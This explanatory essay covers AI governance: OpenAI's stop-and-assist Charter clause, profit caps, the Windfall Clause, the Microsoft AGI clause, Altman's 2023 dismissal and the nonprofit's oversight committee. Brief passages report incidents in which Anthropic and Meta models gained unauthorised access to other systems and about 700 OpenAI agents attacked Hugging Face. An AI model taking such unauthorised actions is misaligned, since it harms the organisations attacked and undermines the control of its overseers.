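In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually direct promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

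The promise follows from the mission, because OpenAI also wrote that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Elsewhere in the Charter, however, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, since policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Together, these passages commit OpenAI to lead until a trustworthy developer is about to build AGI first.

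Such a promise could make a race safer long before OpenAI has to keep it. If the leading developer believed the promise, it would not need to cut corners for fear that OpenAI would overtake it. But the developer would have to believe both that OpenAI would keep its word and that OpenAI would recognise the developer as value-aligned.

In 2026, some critics argued that the clause already applies. Their argument has four premises:

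1. A rival, most plausibly Anthropic, is value-aligned and safety-conscious.
2. That rival is close to building AGI.
3. It is ahead of OpenAI.
4. OpenAI is the judge of all this, and its mission obliges it to judge honestly.

If all four hold, OpenAI should stop competing and start helping.

Anthropic's purpose closely resembles OpenAI's, and according to TIME, Anthropic's chief executive wrote most of OpenAI's Charter. But a similar purpose is weak evidence of similar conduct, and Anthropic's safety record has flaws. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after the models were accidentally left without proper isolation. It judges OpenAI's own incident, in which about 700 AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, to be arguably the most serious. A better objection is that OpenAI promises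 in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and combining two of the strongest developers could do that. But if this objection always succeeds, no leading rival could ever qualify for OpenAI's assistance, and the promise to assist one has no effect.

OpenAI's own forecasts are part of the case that AGI is close. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, a rival of similar strength probably had a better than even chance of success within two years. But the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the system Altman had in mind may not meet that standard. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely. There is no agreed method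 for estimating the probability of either, and OpenAI offered the two-year figure only as a typical example.

It is harder to show that Anthropic is ahead. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were valued about equally in April 2026, at around $800 billion. But a valuation measures commercial prospects, and outsiders can't see either company's unreleased models. Altman's forecast supports the premise about closeness but weakens the premise that Anthropic is ahead, because a company that expects to have AGI within months has no reason to think a rival will get there first.

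The phrase "before we do" more plausibly means that a rival must be ahead of OpenAI. On a looser reading, the rival only has to come close before OpenAI has finished, so a tie would trigger the promise. Two equal companies that had both made the promise would then each have to stop and help the other.

The clause names no outside party to judge whether its conditions hold, so OpenAI makes that judgment itself, even though it has the most to lose if they do. Critics can point out that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. However, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as such an issue, so it is unclear whether yielding to a rival would be one. The critics have shown that OpenAI ought to explain how it would decide, but not that it must already yield, mainly because there is so little evidence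 that a rival is ahead.

### Where the promise stands

OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to stop for a rival, but it has not publicly prepared to keep it either. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) assured California of an "ongoing commitment to its founding principles". On 26 April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes the promise, and Altman did not mention it or explain its absence.

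The nearest replacement for the 2018 promise comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the 2018 promise in that it could apply when no rival is ahead. It is also much vaguer, because it does not specify what would trigger it, does not commit OpenAI to stop competing, and leaves OpenAI to decide when a problem is serious enough.

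Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interpreted the adaptability principle as reserving the right to change course, and several of the others as justifying OpenAI's business decisions. By June, OpenAI (2026) was saying that these five principles guide its work.

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, as Not For Private Gain confirmed in September 2026. The agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 also refer to it, though less forcefully than some summaries suggest. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes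 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also include using those principles.

These conditions give the Charter only limited legal standing. Before the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company had placed the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the agreements, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer was pleased that they mentioned the Charter at all. He had wanted OpenAI to write some of it into the new company's certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI did not. He hoped the Charter would guide the attorneys general in their oversight even if it did not guide the company.

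Whitmer's campaign has since asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to describe how it would carry it out. Until OpenAI does both, rivals have little reason to rely on the promise. Removing the Charter would be visible and would probably bring a legal challenge, but OpenAI could leave it in place for years and never find that a rival qualifies.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants every frontier developer to make the same commitment. This promise depends on what the technology would do to people, so OpenAI could keep it without trusting or helping any rival.

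### The race to the top

Anthropic's plan for influencing its rivals, which Amodei calls the "race to the top", doesn't require any company to yield. It rests on his claim that the probability of disaster from AI isn't fixed but depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If good choices can make the risks very small, a company that makes them and persuades others to copy it can reduce the danger from the whole industry.

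The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this starting point without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But the race to the top only makes sense if competent work and moderate caution will also be enough for far more powerful AI, and he doubts they will be.

Amodei then has to show that good practices spread. He says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that talented people prefer to work for responsible employers, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. His most specific evidence comes from hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few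 candidates.

Mowshowitz likes this effect but sees a flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so the companies they reject may get a false impression of what recruits care about. The evidence is also an anecdote from an interested party, with no count of how many rivals changed their practices. The effect would be fairly easy to test, because companies often publish their safety rules with dates.

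A harder difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that being ahead also accelerates the field. He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a footnote he adds that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, it needs some other justification for being first. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. Since he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", he doesn't think the first race is worth the second.

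Amodei claims that the industry is safer than it would have been if Anthropic had never existed. Outsiders can see when a rival adopts one of Anthropic's practices, but can't easily tell how much sooner the rival released a model because Anthropic was ahead. The available evidence will therefore tend to make Anthropic's strategy look better than it is. Amodei's recent support for slowing down suggests that he takes the risk of speeding up rivals seriously.

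Anthropic's race to the top requires much less trust than OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. A rival can copy a safety test to attract staff or customers, even if it dislikes Anthropic and doubts its motives. But the strategy also gives Anthropic a lasting reason to stay in front. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Unlike OpenAI's condition, this one does not depend on whether another careful company is closer to AGI.

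### Missions as a reason to found rivals

A mission helps people who distrust the current leader start a company of their own. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker investigation of Altman, Mowshowitz recounts that Altman persuaded Musk to fund OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the one to build AI. The belief that OpenAI's founders were "the good guys" was perhaps its main selling point to early recruits, including its future chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Mowshowitz adds that this belief greatly reduced OpenAI's cost of capital. A mission can therefore make it cheaper to enter the race, whether or not the founders later live up to it.

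OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival in certain circumstances may have contributed to the founding of Anthropic. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation describes more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. According to the notes, his top safety demand during negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment was to preserve the clause containing this promise. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger the clause might require. Mowshowitz reports that Altman says he does not remember this, and considers the episode important to understanding why Amodei left. If the notes are right, a year after making the promise OpenAI could no longer keep it in full without Microsoft's consent.

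Amodei and several colleagues later founded Anthropic. His notes include the sentence "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", which is a judgement about whom to trust and doesn't suggest that he and Altman had different missions. In his 2026 essay, Amodei gives a more constructive reason for founding the company, which is that a careful developer could improve the whole industry. Both accounts may be true. He wrote the notes closer to the events, but they give only one side of a bitter dispute and became public through journalists.

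Musk's xAI is a less clear example. Musk helped found OpenAI and later started xAI as a competitor, but xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe, differs from OpenAI's. The split could reflect different values or a personal quarrel as much as distrust. Musk and Altman give conflicting accounts of their falling-out, which reached a courtroom in 2026. Mowshowitz, who is generally a severe critic of Altman's honesty, finds Altman's account more accurate.

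People who leave an AI company because they distrust it and then found their own add another competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if all the teams know one another's capabilities, μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, a third team raises the average chance of disaster from 83% to 88%. Enmity among the three would have to fall to 0.75 to cancel the increase. A company founded on distrust of an existing one seems more likely to raise enmity than to lower it, though its example might make the others more careful in ways the model leaves out.

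## Profit caps and the incentive to race

A company with a public-spirited mission may still depend on investors who want it to win. OpenAI capped its investors' profits from 2019 until October 2025. Some people hoped the cap would make a race for AGI safer, because investors with less to gain from winning would have less reason to cut corners.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. It announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board. These first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any returns above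 that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees also held capped stakes, and directors who held a stake could not vote on payouts.

Suppose an investor puts in an amount *I* under a cap of *k* times, and the investment would earn *R* without a cap. The investor receives the smaller of *R* and *kI*, and the nonprofit receives whatever is left:

investor's payout = min(*R*, *kI*)

In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. If the investment earned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. If it earned $300 million, the investor would keep all of it.

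The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI expected later multiples to be lower and negotiated them with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft's terms came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board with a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. This amount, about seven times the investment, seems to have served as Microsoft's cap. From 2025 it would grow by 20% a year on top of inflation until Microsoft had received it. Ten such increases would bring it to about $570 billion, not counting inflation.

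### How a cap could make a race safer

Suppose OpenAI is competing for a prize of $5 trillion, and skipping some safety tests would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Without a cap, skipping the tests is worth $250 billion to investors (5% of $5 trillion). If caps limit their combined payout to $500 billion, skipping the tests is worth only $25 billion. If the prize is $300 billion, skipping them is worth $15 billion with or without the cap.

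The smaller gain matters only if rushing also costs investors money. If skipping the tests would cost them an average of $50 billion in lawsuits and lost business, uncapped investors would want to skip the tests, but capped investors would want to run them. In this example, the cap changes investors' preference whenever that cost is between $25 billion and $250 billion.

A profit cap does less to discourage haste when the main drawback of haste is the risk of destroying the prize. Suppose a careful developer has a 50% chance of winning and a hasty one has a 55% chance, but one in twenty of the hasty developer's victories ends in a disaster that leaves nothing to collect. The hasty developer collects the prize 52.25% of the time, so haste has the higher expected return whether the prize is worth $5 trillion to investors or $500 billion.

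Even then, a cap might help by lowering enmity. Suppose a rival's safe victory would be worth $400 billion to OpenAI's investors, because their other holdings would benefit from a growing economy. Without a cap, that is 8% of what they would gain from OpenAI's own victory, so their enmity is 0.92. With a $500 billion cap, it is 80%, so their enmity is 0.2. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a rival with a lead of 0.2 over OpenAI could be completely safe (a safety level of 1) and still win with the cap in place, but without it the rival's safety level could be at most 0.22.

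### Problems with the argument

This benefit goes to the capped company's rival. If OpenAI were ahead and its rival had no cap, OpenAI would face the same pressure as before, so a cap at one company helps most when that company is behind.

The cap also has to be low enough to limit the returns investors could plausibly earn. At the trial, Musk testified that OpenAI's 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because returns were capped, according to The Mendocino Voice. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether capped profits were therefore consistent with OpenAI's nonprofit commitments, Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is." He was an interested witness, but the level of the cap does matter. A first-round investor whose stake had grown fiftyfold was still below the cap, and so had the same reason to want more growth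 as an investor in any other start-up.

In the $5 trillion example, skipping the tests adds $250 billion to OpenAI's expected winnings with or without the cap, but under the cap $225 billion of that goes to the nonprofit. So the argument depends on the nonprofit's directors, who control the company, being less tempted by $225 billion than investors would be. They might be, since they can't keep the money and their legal duty is to the mission. But a director who believed the money could cure diseases might feel obliged to win it.

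Some of the people involved want things other than money. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* reports an April 2022 email in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, worried that his company would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. A cap on Microsoft's return did nothing to reduce that fear. Nor does a cap change the motives of a chief executive who wants influence or a place in history.

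Investors may also expect to renegotiate the cap. If they think there is an even chance that OpenAI will lift it before paying them, skipping the tests is worth $137.5 billion to them instead of $25 billion. OpenAI did later lift the cap.

### The Windfall Clause

A similar idea applies to a company's profits instead of its investors' returns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies, long before they earn any extreme profits, sign a binding promise to donate part of them. In its illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. For example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion. The promise would cost companies little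 at first. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the windfall clause to spread the benefits of AI and support people who lose their jobs to it. They designed the rates so that a company would always be better off earning more, so the clause weakens the incentive to hurry much less than a cap does. If the $5 trillion prize were a single year's profit, the company would keep about $4.5 trillion, and skipping the tests would still be worth about $226 billion to it. Under the cap, investors would keep only $500 billion of the prize.

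The clause's advantage in a race is that rivals can all sign it. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each firm pledges a share τ of the prize to good causes. Every firm values those donations to some degree, whoever makes them, so losing becomes less painful. If *w* is how bad a firm considers the donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), enmity falls from *e* to

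*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

When *w* is 0.2, a pledge of half the prize lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.28. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even after the donation, because a disaster is much less likely. If firms considered the donations as bad as a disaster, the clause would change nothing.

The researchers found that firms often gain by joining, especially in more dangerous races. In one of their two-firm examples, each firm would agree to pledge the entire prize if *w* was at most 0.4. However, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the firms have to believe that the winner will pay. A company that had just won most of the world's new wealth might be able to obstruct any court that tried to make it pay.

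### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set a different kind of limit, on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. In 2019 Microsoft became the preferred partner for commercialising OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Not For Private Gain* points out that this left OpenAI free to decide that selling AGI was not in humanity's interest.

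The clause required a definition of AGI that would hold up in a commercial dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the definition changed. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. Under this definition, the clause could not take effect until OpenAI was able to pay those investors up to their caps.

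The clause gave the partners opposite interests, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from disputing the declaration. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration. Microsoft (2025) also announced that it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so the agreement allowed another large company to race for it.

The AGI clause lasted only six more months. OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement on 27 April, under which Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The total payments are limited to $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree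 to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026). This limit is not a profit cap, because Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI, which can rise in value indefinitely.

### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In a letter to employees published in May 2025, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). He expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make OpenAI's services available to everyone. He also told reporters that more capital would make acquisitions easier (Fortune, 2025).

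Investors had been pressing for the change. They put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business without caps, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. *What OpenAI Told California’s Attorney General* adds that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed. The article describes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined because of the company's unusual structure. It contrasts this with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted.

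Altman's reason is only partly convincing. If many companies share the market, none is likely to earn extreme profits, so a high cap would cost investors little. But some of OpenAI's caps were no longer high compared with its value. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, well above the original $92 billion target. A stronger version of his argument is that a capped company has to compete for capital with uncapped ones, so it is hard for one company to keep a cap on its own.

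Critics replied that OpenAI was giving investors money it had promised to the public. Not For Private Gain had quoted Altman's 2020 remark that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value", meaning everything of value that could ever exist within reach. He said this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of "stealing the charity", but the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 after the company's lawyers argued that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the change was justified. Musk said he would appeal.

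The nonprofit gave up both its right to all profits above the caps and a direct stake that press reports had put at about 2%. In return, it received its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. The table shows how the exchange would work if the old caps had totalled $500 billion. It leaves out the 2% stake and the warrant.

| Total value to share | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
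|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better from the exchange if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if OpenAI becomes as powerful as its founders imagined. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrives. By the end of 2025 the nonprofit's shares were worth about $140 billion and its warrant for further shares about $27 billion, while it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain considers the exchange a loss for the public unless the shares and warrant are worth as much as the old rights, which it thinks unlikely. Outsiders can't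 check this because OpenAI has not disclosed the old caps or the full terms of the warrant.

The exchange also moved much of the incentive to hurry from the nonprofit to investors and employees, who now own 74% of the company. In the $5 trillion example, they would gain $185 billion from skipping the tests, up from $25 billion under the cap. The nonprofit would gain $65 billion plus any value from the warrant, compared with $225 billion under the cap.

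The nonprofit's warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needs caution, including in decisions about releasing models. The risk is real, but a short delay probably wouldn't change the payout much. According to OpenAI, it depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so a delay would reduce the payout only if it still lowered the price in 2040.

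## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on profits above the cap but kept control of the company. Nonprofit control means that a charity's board can appoint and remove the people who run a business. To make that control effective, the charity may also have the right to approve certain decisions before the company acts on them and the right to inspect the company's research, models and records. Without inspection, the charity's directors wouldn't know when to use their other powers.

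If OpenAI's managers promised to hold back a dangerous model and then changed their minds, a nonprofit whose powers worked in practice could stop them. OpenAI's board severely tested its power to remove managers in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at a research centre on security and technology. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three other directors had already resigned, which reduced the majority from five to four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for Altman's removal, so the other four directors all had to agree to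 it, which they did.

At about noon on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, five to ten minutes after telling him. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had little notice, and neither it nor any other investor had a vote, because investors held stakes in the for-profit company and not in the charity that controlled it.

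Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that day. On Saturday, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but missed the deadline for a deal. On Sunday, Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated talks at OpenAI's offices. The board then replaced Murati, who had wanted to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

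On Monday, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again, under an interim board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the economist Lawrence Summers. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. In return, Altman and Brockman agreed not to rejoin the board immediately, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

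Altman's dismissal was never legally overturned, and even after Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman. But the board could not stop staff from leaving. Microsoft could employ them all, and it already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of the same work there. Investors could withhold money. A planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion was also in doubt, which gave employees with shares a financial reason to want Altman back, regardless of their loyalty to him.

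If the board had not given in, the charity might have been left controlling a company with hardly any researchers, while the researchers worked at Microsoft, outside any charity's authority. The board's power of removal was hard to use because using it risked destroying the company it was supposed to control.

The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and Shear denied that a disagreement over safety was the cause. Toner gave a fuller account only in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, the board had been unable to oversee Altman properly well before it tried to remove him. Two months before she spoke, a law firm's investigation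 had concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he had rejoined the board. The New Yorker later reported that the firm released no written report, so outsiders can't weigh its findings against Toner's account.

The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side made first contact. He said he opposed the idea and that it soon collapsed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. According to other accounts, Amodei turned the board down. These accounts establish that the two sides discussed a merger, but not that one was ever close. Still, a charity's directors had been willing at least to discuss handing their company to its closest rival, whatever its investors thought.

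### The restructuring and its conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and make it a minority shareholder that funded charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI abandoned that plan in May 2025, after scrutiny from critics and two attorneys general. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation (PBC), though with less power than before. The table compares the three arrangements and is based mostly on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

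| Power | Before October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Managed the for-profit company directly | A minority shareholder's vote | Sole power to appoint the company's directors |
| Remove | Could dismiss the chief executive directly | A minority shareholder's vote | Can remove the company's directors, as can two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
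| Approve | Could overrule any decision | None | Safety and security decisions, and certain changes to the company's structure |
| Inspect | Full access as manager | No special access | Access to research, AI models and employees |

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over the restructuring because they supervise charities, and they agreed not to object to it in return for 20 concessions. Keeping the nonprofit in control also preserved their authority. They can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for instance by leaving in place company directors who undermine it. They would have had almost no say over the company if the nonprofit had become an ordinary minority shareholder.

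The most important concession is the rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security matters. If a two-month delay would make a model safer but cost the company $5 billion, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could decide that the loss to stockholders outweighed the gain in safety, but OpenAI's directors may not consider that loss.

Directors could still find reasons to hurry. A director might argue that the $5 billion would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the lead during the delay. The rule allows both arguments because they are about the mission. The second is the one that leads two sincere developers to race each other. The wording of the mission also matters, because the mission is now the only standard and no longer mentions safety. A director can still reasonably argue that AI has to be safe to benefit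 humanity.

The rule also covers only part of the company's business. Under the agreements, safety and security issues include everything that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does or decides, but it isn't clear what else counts. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had earlier reserved for it.

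The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. The nonprofit must give written approval before the company changes its mission, sells or merges material assets, or creates new shares that carry votes for directors. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. Senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly.

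It is unclear how much these rules would have helped the directors of 2023. A large enough majority of investors can now remove some of the directors. If a chief executive misled the board about safety tests, that would presumably count as a safety issue, so directors could ignore the effect on the share price. Misleading the board about a start-up fund might not count as one, and directors would then have to consider stockholders too. The agreements also would not prevent employees from threatening to resign, as 745 did in 2023.

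### The committee's record

The SSC was much less independent at first. When OpenAI (2024) created it in May 2024, the committee made recommendations to the full board, and Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee later that year and now chairs the committee. Altman left it in September 2024. An unpublished document from that month apparently defines the committee's powers, and the 2025 agreements require those powers to remain consistent with what they were before the restructuring.

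Most public evidence about how the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model's release. On many other occasions, it had asked for more information before its final review, and the wait had delayed the release. He also said that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic, called this encouraging but noted that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee made the requests. The requests may date from before the restructuring.

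The absence of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for delays managers will accept. Kolter's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the committee has done more than approve whatever the company submits.

A veto on releases also can't prevent harm that happens before release. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. The SSC's authority to oversee development and require precautions probably covers such tests, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered its questions about his views. But OpenAI promised that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

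The committee's role in OpenAI's clearest act of restraint is also unknown. In September 2026, the company withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI for the choice but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. An SSC decision would only partly answer that objection, because the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. But if rivals knew that the committee had insisted on withholding the model, they would have reason to think it could insist again when managers were less willing.

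### Directors, staff and OpenAI's reply

The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is weaker because nine people sit on both boards. To use it, they would have to remove themselves or colleagues who had joined them in the decisions at issue. The restructuring agreements require these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board.

Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that six of the nonprofit's ten directors also have business ties to OpenAI, including Altman, who has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. Two directors joined in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, and both of their companies are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds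 two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointments to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's board judge who is. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board could meet the requirement by counting every director who isn't an employee as independent.

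Part-time directors also need staff to investigate on their behalf. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost, but the contract that sets out this support is secret. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders*, they included a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and heads of its AI safety and life sciences work. These people mainly manage the nonprofit's spending, which it expected to reach at least $1 billion over the following year. By September, the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

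Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests that this was a deliberate division of labour. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this description overlooks the committee's duties. However, Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the agreements don't require the nonprofit to do. Still, a committee that gets all its information from the company will struggle to discover what the company has missed or prefers not to mention.

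OpenAI's most substantial response so far was its announcement on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation stated that he would only be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore appears to fill the seat that the agreements required OpenAI to create by late October for a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. This is consistent with nine directors still sitting on both boards in October.

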